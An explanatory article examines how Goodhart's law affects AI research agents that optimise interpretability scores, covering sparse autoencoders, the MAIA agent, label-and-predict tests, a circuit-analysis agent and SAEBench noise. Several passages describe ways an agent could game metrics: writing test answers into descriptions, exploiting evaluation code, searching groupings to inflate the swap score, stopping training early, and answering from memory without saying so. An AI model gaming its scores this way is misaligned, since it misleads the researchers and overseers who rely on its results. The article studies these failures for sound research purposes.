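# Goodhart's law when AI agents optimise interpretability metrics

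## Interpretability metrics, research agents and Goodhart's law

Under Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises it as a target. The law now matters for interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do, because researchers have begun to give experiments to AI agents and to guide those agents with a score. A research agent is a language model that uses tools to design, run and interpret experiments over many steps. It proposes an explanation of some part of a model, or a better tool for examining one, receives a score, and tries again, sometimes hundreds of times. The score is an interpretability metric, which its designers intend to show how well an explanation or tool reveals what a model computes. If the score rises but understanding does not improve, researchers are left with a wrong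 picture of the model and a good score that seems to confirm it.

### What the metrics stand in for

Engineers choose how a language model learns, but not what it learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it. Mechanistic interpretability tries to close that gap by studying activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a network computes as it processes text. Researchers hope this will help make AI safer, partly because behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a dangerous capability but not that it lacks one. A model that deceives its users may also behave well when tested.

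Single neurons are a poor place to look for concepts, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated ones. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents many more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share neurons. A feature here is a pattern in the activations, usually a direction in activation space, that corresponds to a concept and changes the model's behaviour when researchers strengthen or suppress it. Superposition remains a hypothesis, and neurons can respond to unrelated concepts even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

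A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a standard tool for pulling such features apart. It is a network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns $h$ into a list of coefficients $z$, one for each dictionary entry and nearly all of them zero; a decoder $D$ multiplies each entry's direction by its coefficient and adds up the results to reconstruct $h$. The dictionary is several times larger than the activation, often four to eight times, yet one popular design allows only a few dozen to 150 entries to be active at once. Training minimises

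$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where the squared error punishes a bad reconstruction, $\|z\|_1$ is the total size of the coefficients, and $\lambda$ sets how hard the training pushes for sparsity. Afterwards a person or a language model looks at the texts that activate an entry most strongly and gives it a label, "river bank" for instance.

Nobody can check this dictionary against the correct one, because nobody knows the correct one for a real language model. Suppose the activations come from some true dictionary, $h = D^*z^* + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small error. A perfect SAE would recover $D^*$ and $z^*$ up to the order and scale of the entries. In theory, this recovery is guaranteed when the true directions are close to perpendicular. Barez and colleagues point out that in large language models they probably are not, in which case several different sparse combinations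 can produce the same activation. As a result, when researchers train the same SAE twice on the same data with different random seeds, often fewer than half of the features come out the same.

Researchers score SAEs on what they can measure, such as the reconstruction error, whether the language model still behaves normally when the reconstruction replaces the original activation, and how often a general feature fails to activate where it should. SAEBench, the standard suite for SAEs, collects such proxies. Each is a reasonable sign of a good dictionary, but none directly measures understanding. Even when no agent is optimising these metrics, better reconstruction at a given level of sparsity does not reliably improve results on the tasks people want the features for. Researchers have ground truth, a known correct answer, only where they built the feature or rule themselves, and they may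 learn little about large language models from a system simple enough for that.

### Three things an agent can improve

An agent can write an explanation of a neuron, a feature or a circuit (a group of components that together produce some behaviour). The score reflects how well the explanation predicts what the component does. The agent MAIA does this for components of vision models.

The agent can also work on a tool, rewriting the code or training recipe of an SAE or a probe (a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a given concept is present). The score is then a property of the tool, such as an SAE's reconstruction error or a probe's accuracy.

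The agent can instead build a model that is readable from the start. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had coding agents invent small prediction models for tables of data. They scored the models partly on simulatability, which is how well a reader (here, another language model) can predict a model's behaviour from its description alone.

In all these cases, an agent searches over explanations, tools or designs, and the risk discussed here is that researchers come to believe something false about a model. A separate problem arises when developers train the studied model itself against an interpretability signal, for example by penalising it whenever a probe detects deception. The model's internals can then change until the probe no longer works.

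### The autoresearch loop

Agents of this kind mostly work in an autoresearch loop, in which the agent edits code, runs an evaluation, keeps or drops the change, and repeats. The best-known example is *autoresearch*, a small public code repository by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026). His agent tries to improve the training of a small language model, but the same loop can be applied to interpretability.

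Three files matter. One holds the data preparation and the evaluation code, and it stays fixed. One holds the whole model and its training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. The last is a page of plain-language instructions, which the human writes and revises. A run goes like this:

1. The agent edits the training file to try an idea.
2. It trains the model for exactly five minutes.
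3. The evaluation code computes a single number, validation bits per byte: roughly, how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of text that it did not train on. Lower is better.
4. If the number improved, the change stays. If not, the agent goes back to the previous version.
5. The agent logs the result and starts again.

This gives about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night. Fortune (2026) reported that over two days the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training. When Karpathy applied them to a somewhat larger model, it trained 11% faster.

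The design rules out some easy ways to improve the score. Every experiment gets the same five minutes, so the agent cannot improve its score by using more computing time. The metric counts bytes, so changing how the model splits text into tokens doesn't help either. More importantly, the metric is very close to the goal, because by most accounts a language model that predicts unseen text better is a better language model.

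Interpretability has no metric comparable to bits per byte. To apply the loop to interpretability, one replaces the training file with the code of an SAE, a written description, or a readable model, and replaces bits per byte with an interpretability metric. The loop still runs, but no step requires the agent to explain why a change helped, and changes are now kept or discarded according to a proxy whose distance from the goal nobody knows. Barez and colleagues list this among the risks of automating the field. When automated interpretability feeds back into the models it studies, they write, the process may saturate the metrics without improving mechanistic understanding.

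Distinguishing search scores from held-out scores helps show which results deserve trust. A search score is the metric that the agent sees and tries to improve during the loop. A held-out score comes from a metric or test set that the agent neither sees nor gets feedback from while it searches. Karpathy's small model never trains on the validation text, but the agent gets a result on that text after every experiment, and it ran 700 of them. Bits per byte on the validation text is therefore a search score, despite the word "validation". The 11% result on the larger model is closer to a held-out score because it comes from a setting outside the search.

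In *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (Ju, 2026), agents sped up a program that finds, for each point in a particle-physics data set, all neighbours within a fixed radius. The program had to return exactly the same neighbours as a brute-force search. The fastest version cut the running time from about 360 to 260 milliseconds and passed the existing tests. A later audit outside the optimisation loop, by a different agent, found that this version had changed the order of some additions, and that the resulting rounding errors moved a few points across the boundary of the radius. The repaired program took 268 milliseconds, so most of the gain was real. A search score can be slightly wrong about a large improvement, as it was here, or show an improvement where there is none. Ju could tell which had happened by comparing the results with an exact answer, which doesn't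 exist for the features of a language model.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version explains how the collapse happens, and the remedy depends on the mechanism.

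Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They note that several often operate together. In their model, a regulator (whoever does the choosing) cares about a goal $G$ but can observe only a metric $M$, and so accepts whatever scores above some threshold $c$. Raising $c$ means selecting more strictly. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimising for $M$ in this way breaks the statistical relationship between $M$ and $G$.

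The regressional variant needs only noise. If the metric is the goal plus a random error, $M = G + \text{noise}$, the highest scorer tends to be both good and lucky, so its true quality is on average lower than its score. If quality and noise both follow a bell curve with the same spread, an SAE that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point better than average. In practice, this noise comes from random seeds. When the scores of two SAE designs differ by less than those of two runs of the same design, a loop that keeps the higher scorer is partly selecting lucky seeds. According to Barez and colleagues, few published comparisons have rigorously accounted for this.

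*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of intelligent agents, calls this the variant that seems easiest to beat, by using Bayes' rule to discount each score by as much as the noise warrants. Manheim and Garrabrant say that it cannot be avoided. I think both are right, but about different things. The discount corrects the researcher's estimate of how good the winner is. But if every candidate is equally noisy, the discount doesn't change the ranking, so the researcher still picks the same SAE, which won partly by luck.

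El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of over-optimising a measure depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. They distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it does harm. Goodhart's law is more likely to hold when the tail is long. Suppose the evaluation script in a research loop has a rare bug that awards full marks to a broken SAE. A researcher who tries five designs will probably never trigger the bug, but an agent that tries hundreds may well do so, and the loop will then keep the broken SAE.

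In extremal Goodhart, a metric may track the goal well over the range in which people studied it but badly beyond that range, as a wind gauge under-reads in winds stronger than it was designed for. Discounting for noise does not help, because the change does not show up in the past data. In SAEs, for example, having fewer active features makes an activation easier to read, up to a point. But under pressure for sparsity, an SAE can develop feature absorption. Suppose one feature fires on words starting with S and a more specific one fires on the word "short". The SAE is sparser if the specific feature carries both meanings, so the general one stops firing on "short". The count of active features falls and the reconstruction stays good, but the feature that researchers have labelled "starts with S" now has gaps that they have no reason to suspect from the label. This example fits the extremal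 variant only loosely, since absorption may appear gradually rather than at a sharp boundary.

In the causal variant, acting on the metric, or on something connected with it, breaks the link between the metric and the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models that learn from an imperfect model of human preferences, gives the example of answer length. Long answers may tend to be better because informative answers are both long and good, but selecting for length itself makes answers longer without making them better.

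The SAE objective above contains a purer case of Goodhart's law. Researchers want few active features, but gradient descent cannot work on a count, so they penalise the total size of the coefficients instead. Dividing every coefficient by ten and multiplying every dictionary direction by ten cuts the penalty to a tenth, yet the number of active features stays the same and so does the reconstruction, since $(10D)(z/10) = Dz$. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher who changes the grades. The standard fix is to hold the length of every dictionary direction at one, which works because gradient descent only follows the slope of the formula it is given.

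Adversarial Goodhart involves an actor with aims of its own. It includes what economists call cobra effects, in which an incentive creates the behaviour that ruins the measure. The name comes from a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect the reward. A research agent instructed to raise a score is in much the same position as the breeders. In the work of Singh and colleagues, an agent could have raised the simulatability score by writing the answers to the test questions into a model's description. The researchers told it not to, and kept 157 of their 200 tests out of the optimisation loop as a check.

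Printing the answers and rescaling the coefficients both improve the metric without improving anything else. Fixing the length of the dictionary directions permanently prevents the rescaling, but an agent that can read or guess the evaluation code can look for another exploit after one is fixed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* excluded deliberate manipulation of the proxy from its measurements on the grounds that the models of 2022 were not capable enough to do it, and cautioned that its results might stop holding once models were.

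## How an agent's explanations are scored, and what the scores miss

To improve an explanation iteratively, an agent needs a numerical score for it. Researchers have mostly scored explanations by testing either whether a reader can predict from the text when a component will activate, or whether the text agrees with what human experts have published about that component. An explanation can pass either test and still be wrong or contain almost no information.

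### MAIA

MAIA, which Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues presented in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), explains parts of vision models, such as a single neuron in an image classifier. It runs on GPT-4V, a long-superseded OpenAI model that could read both text and images. The agent gets a task in plain language and writes short Python programs that run experiments on the neuron. It can pass the neuron any list of images and get back the activation on each, with the responsible region highlighted. Its other tools let it

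- fetch the 15 images from a standard photo collection that activate the neuron most strongly;
- generate new images from a written prompt;
- edit an image by instruction;
- ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which knows nothing of the earlier experiments, to describe what the highlighted regions show;
- log results for later experiments.

Suppose the top 15 images all contain bow ties. MAIA might then generate a bow tie on a child and another on a dog, to see whether the wearer matters. It might also edit one picture to replace the tie with a plain shirt. If the activation drops after the edit, the tie probably caused the activation. The agent revises its hypothesis after each round and finishes with a description and a short label.

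To score these descriptions, Rott Shaham and colleagues took 100 neurons from each of three vision models. They compared MAIA with MILAN, an older system that labels a neuron without running experiments, and with eight interpretability researchers who used MAIA's tools on a quarter of the neurons. The test has four steps:

1. A new copy of GPT-4 reads each description and writes seven image prompts that should activate the neuron and seven that should not. For "intricate masks", these might include "a Venetian mask" and "a red bus".
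2. The prompts from all the descriptions of a neuron go into one pool of 42.
3. Another copy of GPT-4 picks the seven prompts that fit each description best and the seven that fit it worst.
4. An image generator draws the pictures, and the researchers measure the neuron's real activation on them.

In the last block of the classifier ResNet-152, images that fitted MAIA's descriptions produced an average activation of 7.10, against 1.74 for images that did not. The human experts' descriptions gave 7.89 and 1.99, and MILAN's gave 5.41 and 2.04. In the first block of another model, CLIP, the two sets of images for MAIA's descriptions produced almost the same activation, 2.10 and 2.07. With the experts' descriptions, the images that should have activated the neurons scored lower than the rest, at 1.65 against 2.15. Perhaps nobody could describe those neurons, or perhaps images generated from short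 prompts are a poor test for neurons that respond to simple visual patterns.

The test can also miss half of what a neuron does. Suppose a neuron responds to trains and to musical instruments, but the description mentions only trains. The seven best-fitting prompts will all be about trains, the neuron will respond to every one, and the description will get a high score. Prompts about instruments enter the pool only if another description mentions them, and GPT-4 may still not pick them. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that the test mainly compares labelling methods, and is informative only if those methods produce relevant prompts.

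MAIA's developers also built 85 synthetic neurons for which they knew the correct description. Each was an object detector that responded to a written concept (such as stripes), to either of two concepts, or to one concept only when another was present (such as a dog with a leash). Human judges saw the true concept and two descriptions, and chose the better match. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of trials and to the human experts' in 53%. This is better evidence than the activation scores, but it covers only concepts simple enough for a detector to find, and the preferred description may still be poor.

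MAIA also did well on a practical task in which the wording of its descriptions could not affect the score. The researchers took a network trained on pictures of four dog breeds, in which each breed usually appeared against the same kind of background, and asked MAIA which of 50 neurons responded to the dog regardless of the background. A simple classifier that used only the 22 neurons MAIA chose reached 83.7% accuracy on pictures with different backgrounds, compared with 73.1% for the original network and 70.5% for 22 neurons picked at random.

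Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA needed human supervision because it tended towards confirmation bias and drew conclusions from too few images. The fresh copy of GPT-4V was meant to limit this bias. The image tools also sometimes left in an object that MAIA had asked them to remove, so the experiment did not test what it was meant to test. Results improved with a better image generator, which suggests that the tools were limiting MAIA's performance. The researchers also warn against treating a report that finds no problems as proof of safety: "Absence of evidence (from MAIA) is not evidence of absence".

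Later work has kept the design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapted the interface for newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA agent to label visual concepts and gives it up to 25 rounds per concept. Its compact instructions, written for small local models, tell the agent to try one to three prompts or edits at a time and to stop when it is confident. This saves memory, but an agent prone to confirmation bias and to relying on small samples could easily stop too soon.

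### Labels that predict when a feature activates

Labelling an SAE feature usually doesn't require an agent. One model, the explainer, writes the label from texts that strongly activate the feature. A second model, the simulator, gets only the label and some new texts, and predicts where the feature will activate. The score measures how well these predictions match the real activations, for example as a correlation or as the share of texts that the simulator classifies correctly.

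OpenAI researchers introduced this approach in 2023 for neurons in language models. Bau Lab's summary *Automated Interpretability* reports that in that work, larger explainers wrote slightly better labels and larger simulators predicted better, though still not as well as people. Scores fell steeply as the model under study grew. A low score can therefore come from a poor explainer, a poor simulator, or a component that no short phrase describes.

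High scores are also hard to interpret. In an invented example, a feature activates on 100 of 100,000 texts, and all 100 are about river banks. A careless explainer labels the feature "nature and landscapes", which fits 2,000 of the texts, including those 100. The tester gives the simulator 50 texts that activate the feature and 50 random ones that do not. The simulator gets the first 50 right. Because the label fits only about 2% of the random texts, it gets about one of those wrong, so its accuracy is 99%. Yet the feature activates on only 5% of the texts that fit the label, so anyone who used it to detect landscapes would miss the other 95%.

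The precise label, "river banks", would score 100%, which is one point better, but noise in SAEBench's automated interpretation score could easily hide that gap. The scores differ clearly only if the tester replaces the random texts with close misses about mountains, lakes and forests. The vague label is then wrong for all 50 of these texts and its accuracy drops to 50%, while the precise label stays at 100%.

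The opposite mistake, an explanation that is too narrow, can also pass. If the feature also activates weakly on texts about bank loans, but the tester takes positive examples only from the strongest activations, "river banks" will look like a complete description. An agent that optimises the score has no reason to avoid either mistake if the test doesn't detect it.

Even an accurate label describes only when a feature activates, not what the model uses it for. The feature may also reflect nothing the model has learned, since researchers have obtained high explanation scores on networks with random weights.

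### An agent against six published circuits

Researchers analyse a circuit to find out what each component contributes to the model's answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent for this task and scored it against the work of human experts.

The best-known of their circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The circuit's components are attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to the current position. The published analysis of the language model GPT-2 small sorts 18 heads into six groups. For example, name movers copy the recipient's name to the end of the sentence, and S-inhibition heads keep them from copying the subject's name.

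The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.1, gets 20 example sentences and one component to explain. It can look at which words a head attends to and translate the head's output into the words that output makes more likely. It can also replace the head's output with its output from a different sentence and see how the prediction changes, a technique called activation patching. In each round it interprets the last results, writes down several hypotheses and designs new experiments. When it has explained every component, Claude groups them by function.

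Haklay and colleagues took six circuits from published studies, ranging from 8 heads in GPT-2 small to 64 in LLaMA-7B. A judge model, GPT-5, read each of the agent's explanations and chose the published description that fitted it best. One score measured how often this choice was right for single components, and another did the same for whole groups. A third score, calculated without the judge, measured how much the agent's groups overlapped with the experts' groups.

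A forced choice makes it easy for vague explanations to score well, because an explanation only has to resemble the right description more than the others. For example, one of the circuits completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The experts sorted its parts into just two groups, one that finds the starting year and one that does the comparison. A judge that guessed at random would be right half the time, and "deals with the year in the sentence" might be enough to get credit for the first group.

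For comparison, the researchers gave the same model a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in a single pass. This one-shot system could not run experiments. The agent made 6,382 tool calls in all, averaging 14.2 calls over 4.5 rounds for each component. Both systems came fairly close to the experts but did not consistently match them, and the agent did not consistently outperform the one-shot system.

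Haklay and colleagues argue that the scores are too flawed to determine whether the agent's experiments added anything.

Some of the expert labels are doubtful. The published analysis of the IOI circuit in another model, Pythia-160M, calls one component a "previous-token" head, which means it attends to the word just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When the researchers checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. A circuit in LLaMA-7B tracks which object is in which box, and its published analysis describes 40 heads as "value fetchers" that attend to the correct object and copy it. Over 500 examples, 28 of the 40 gave the correct object their highest attention less than half the time. One did so in 17% of cases, and in 66% its output pointed most strongly to a wrong object. A head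 can still help without attending most to the right word, so these figures don't refute every label. But an agent that described such a head accurately could lose marks for it, and an agent trained against the published labels would learn to repeat their mistakes.

The scores also don't reflect how a system reached its answer. While studying a name mover head, the agent wrote new sentences with other verbs, with three people, and with companies in place of people, and it concluded that the head works only for human names. The one-shot system cannot do any of this. But the judge only picks the closest published description, so the agent's extra conclusion doesn't affect its score, whether or not the conclusion is right.

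The third problem is that models can recall published analyses from memory. When the researchers asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any tools, it reproduced much of the published analysis. It gave the correct layer and number for all three name movers, all four S-inhibition heads and all four induction heads (which detect repeated patterns). Its duplicate-token group included two heads that the published analysis does not place there. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

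Nothing in the ordinary runs would have revealed that Claude had effectively seen the solution. It did not mention recognising the task, most of its explanations avoided the published terms, and its answers were imperfect. On the box-tracking circuit, Claude said that it did not know the published work, yet it guessed a broadly similar mechanism. The literature covers so few kinds of circuit that an informed guess can come close to the published answer.

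### Scrambling the evidence

To find out whether Claude was using its experiments or its memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results that it received on the IOI task. They shuffled the numbers in each result at random and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot \text{original} + \alpha\cdot \text{shuffled}.$$

Claude sees the true results at $\alpha = 0$ and only shuffled ones at $\alpha = 1$. For both the agent and the one-shot system, accuracy hardly changed up to $\alpha = 0.7$ and then fell sharply. Memory alone cannot explain their scores, because noise should make little difference to answers recited from memory.

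The flat stretch is harder to interpret. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to "Mary". At $\alpha = 0.7$, about 0.24 stays on "Mary" and a false peak of 0.56 lands on a random word, so any single result is misleading. But if each result is shuffled separately, the false peak moves from sentence to sentence while the smaller true peak stays on the right name, so a careful reader of ten sentences could still find it. Claude may have done this, or it may have filled the gaps from memory. Haklay and colleagues leave both explanations open.

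The sharp fall doesn't rule out memory either. The agent's instructions require it to base its conclusions only on actual experimental results, so a model that knew the circuit but followed those instructions would also give bad answers when all its results were nonsense. An unpublished circuit would be a cleaner test, but it would have no expert answer to score against.

### Scoring without experts

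Haklay and colleagues propose a metric that needs no expert labels. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged. A head has two parts that they can exchange separately. The KQ part (key and query) determines which words the head attends to, and the OV part (output and value) determines what information it copies from them. The distance between two heads is

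$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right).$$

JSD stands for Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here it compares the model's predictions for the next word before and after the swap, over 40 examples of the task. If neither swap changes the predictions, the JSD is zero.

The silhouette score then uses these distances to rate a grouping. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Its silhouette is

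$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

which approaches 1 when the head sits close to its own group and far from the rest, and turns negative when another group would suit it better. The grouping's score is the average over all heads.

Random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18 on average. The other results, for the five circuits that Haklay and colleagues report, were as follows:

| Circuit | Experts | Agent, mean | Agent, best run | One-shot, best run | Kendall's τ |
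|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.739 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.034 |
| Acronyms | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.506 |
| Coloured objects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.318 |
| Box tracking | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.08 | 0.378 |

Kendall's τ, in the last column, measures how closely the metric's ranking of the systems' groupings matches their ranking by agreement with the experts. It runs from −1 to 1. With a τ of 0.739, someone using the metric to choose between two groupings would pick the one closer to the experts' about 87% of the time. For Pythia-160M the figure is about 52%, little better than chance.

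On three of the circuits, the best machine-made grouping scored higher than the experts' grouping. The machine-made groupings may be better, which is plausible given how doubtful some expert labels are, or the metric may favour something other than shared function. The correlations cannot show which explanation is right, because they compare the metric with the expert groupings it is supposed to replace.

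### How an agent could raise the swap score

Haklay and colleagues call their metric a proof of concept and did not ask an agent to optimise it. The analysis below is therefore based on the formula, not on experimental results.

The main weakness of the formula is that it depends only on which heads are in which group, not on the explanations. In the original system, the groups come from the agent's written descriptions, so poor descriptions tend to produce poor groups. But an agent that optimises the score directly could measure the swap distances itself, search for the grouping with the highest silhouette, and write the descriptions afterwards. The acronym circuit has only 8 heads, which allow 4,140 possible groupings, so a program could try them all in moments. The winning groups might even be real ones, but the score would be the same if every description read "supports the task".

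A high-scoring grouping could also sort heads by importance instead of function. Swapping two heads that barely affect the output changes almost nothing, whatever their functions, so the distance between them is small. Swapping a weak head with a strong one disrupts the strong head's function, so that distance is large. Suppose two weak heads are 0.02 apart and both are 0.30 from the strong heads. If the two weak heads form one group, each has a silhouette of $(0.30-0.02)/0.30 \approx 0.93$, even if their functions are unrelated.

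Depth in the network may distort the metric in a similar way. Heads in different layers receive differently processed information, so two heads with the same job may not be interchangeable. An agent could then raise its score by splitting a real functional group into early and late halves. Depth might partly explain why the experts' grouping scores only 0.02 on coloured objects, where one of their three groups spans layers 10 to 21, but nobody has tested this.

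The metric also doesn't detect when an agent answers from memory. An agent that recited the experts' groups for IOI in GPT-2 small without running any experiments would score 0.21, the same as the best one-shot run.

One strength of the metric is that its distances come from the model's own behaviour, so an agent that cannot change the model or the evaluation code cannot change them by clever wording. But the correlations with expert groups come from systems that had no access to the metric, so they are weak evidence about the groupings that a direct search would find, which is the situation in extremal Goodhart.

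One possible repair is to score the descriptions as well, by asking a reader to predict from them which heads can be swapped without harm. A description such as "supports the task" would then fail. But this is still the label-and-predict method, applied to swaps instead of activations, and a vague description could still score well if the test compared only heads with very different functions.

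## Noisy benchmarks and the best of many attempts

When an agent works on a tool instead of an explanation, its score usually comes from a benchmark that researchers already use to compare such tools. Benchmark scores vary by chance between runs. This variation does little harm when a researcher compares two designs and sees a large difference, but more when an agent tries a hundred designs and keeps the highest scorer, which is a case of regressional Goodhart.

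### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, assembled eight tests and ran them on more than 200 SAEs. The core metrics include the reconstruction error and a score called loss recovered, which measures how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}.$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. If these are 2.5, 2.8 and 10, the SAE has recovered 96% of the loss.

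Sparse probing tests whether a few dictionary entries capture a known concept. Given biographies of doctors and of other people, for example, the benchmark picks the $k$ entries whose average activation differs most between the two groups. It trains a small classifier on those entries alone and reports its accuracy on new texts. The original version uses five data sets, and a later version called sae-probes uses 113.

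Automated interpretation, or autointerp, applies the label-and-predict test to 1,000 randomly chosen entries, with 14 texts for each. Ten of the 14 are random, so a simulator that marked every text as inactive would be correct about 71% of the time.

RAVEL tests whether researchers can change one fact in a model without disturbing others. They copy the values of selected dictionary entries from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The cause score is high if the model now places Paris in Japan, and the isolation score is high if it still gives French as the language of Paris. The disentanglement score is the average of the two.

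The last two tests set dictionary entries to zero. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as biographies in which all the doctors are men, so it can use gender as a shortcut. The test zeroes the $N$ entries most associated with gender and measures what fraction of the lost accuracy this recovers on balanced data. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains one classifier for each of several professions and zeroes the $N$ entries that matter most to one of them. The score is the drop in that classifier's accuracy minus the average drop in the others. If zeroing 50 entries lowers the nurse classifier's accuracy by 12 percentage points and the others' by 3 on average, TPP at "top-50" is 0.09.

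### One SAE, scored five times

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who had helped develop SAEBench, audited six of these tests and the core metrics. In his simplest experiment, he scored the same published SAE five times. It had about 65,000 entries and was trained on Gemma-2-2b, a small Google language model. Only the random seed changed between runs (in autointerp, for example, the seed determines which entries the test samples), so any difference in the scores was noise.

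| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, $k=5$ | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, $k=1$ | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR top-500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP top-500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP top-50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

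The last column shows how far apart two SAEs must score, with one evaluation each, for a researcher to be 95% confident that they really differ. This threshold is 3.93 times the standard deviation $s$. The difference between two noisy scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$, and because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, the usual multiplier of 1.96 rises to 2.78. On TPP top-50, another SAE would need to score almost twice as high as this one for a single comparison to show a difference at that confidence level.

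The noise depends on the SAE as well as the metric. The standard deviation of TPP top-50 was only 0.006 for SAEs trained on GPT-2 small and 0.003 for those trained on Llama-3.1-8B. An agent's developers would therefore have to measure the noise on their own SAEs.

RAVEL's disentanglement score varies less across seeds than either of its components. The cause and isolation scores have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, while the disentanglement score, which is their average, has a standard deviation of 0.001. If the two components varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. A seed that raises one component probably lowers the other by about the same amount.

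Karvonen and colleagues made reproducibility a design requirement for SAEBench. Fixing the random seed makes a score repeatable but not more accurate. If the seed happens to favour one SAE, that SAE will get the same inflated score on every run, and an agent that reran the evaluation to check its result might take the repeated score as confirmation.

### Checking the scores against known features

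A metric could be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. To test for this, Chanin used a synthetic model whose activations are sums of 16,384 known features. He trained 35 SAEs on it, with five architectures at seven levels of sparsity, and compared each with the true dictionary. His main ground-truth measure pairs the SAE's directions with true features and averages how closely each pair aligns. He then calculated the rank correlation between this measure and the benchmark scores. Like Kendall's τ, this correlation runs from −1 to 1.

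Sparse probing did reasonably well. On tasks that combined several features, all of which the SAEs were large enough to learn, the correlation was 0.87 at $k=16$. On tasks about single features it was only 0.49, partly because nearly every SAE scored above 99% accuracy even though their dictionaries varied widely in quality. Once a metric reaches its ceiling, an agent can learn almost nothing from it about which changes help.

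At its standard setting of top-10, TPP had a correlation of −0.03 with dictionary quality, practically zero. For SCR, the correlation was 0.65 at top-10, −0.15 at top-100 and −0.64 at top-500, where better dictionaries tended to get worse scores. Even at top-10, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. An agent that pushed the score above that of the perfect SAE would have to move away from the correct dictionary.

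These results come from one synthetic design and may not carry over to language models. In variants of the design, the correlation for SCR top-10 ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, although each variant had only five trained SAEs. The comparison excludes autointerp and RAVEL because they need real text and a real language model.

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP, but another of his experiments shows that they detect a fault that other tests miss. He took a real SAE and shuffled its dictionary, so that each entry activated on the same texts as before but stood for the wrong direction. This made the SAE useless for reconstructing or editing activations, yet its sparse probing score was 0.857, compared with 0.858 for the intact SAE, and its sae-probes and autointerp scores did not change either. These three tests measure only when entries activate. SCR, TPP and RAVEL measure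 what the entries do, and the shuffled SAE failed all of them. An agent that optimised only sae-probes, the most reliable of the benchmark's tests in the audit, could therefore ruin the dictionary without lowering its score.

### Small differences between SAEs

Chanin first trained four very different SAEs on a real language model and scored them repeatedly during training to see whether the metrics could distinguish them. Two used a plain architecture, and two were Matryoshka SAEs, in which smaller dictionaries nest inside the full one and each has to reconstruct the activation by itself. Reconstruction improved steadily in all four during training, but TPP and SCR at top-500 fell. TPP lost between 0.026 and 0.062 per billion training tokens. An agent that could change the length of training could therefore raise either score by stopping early.

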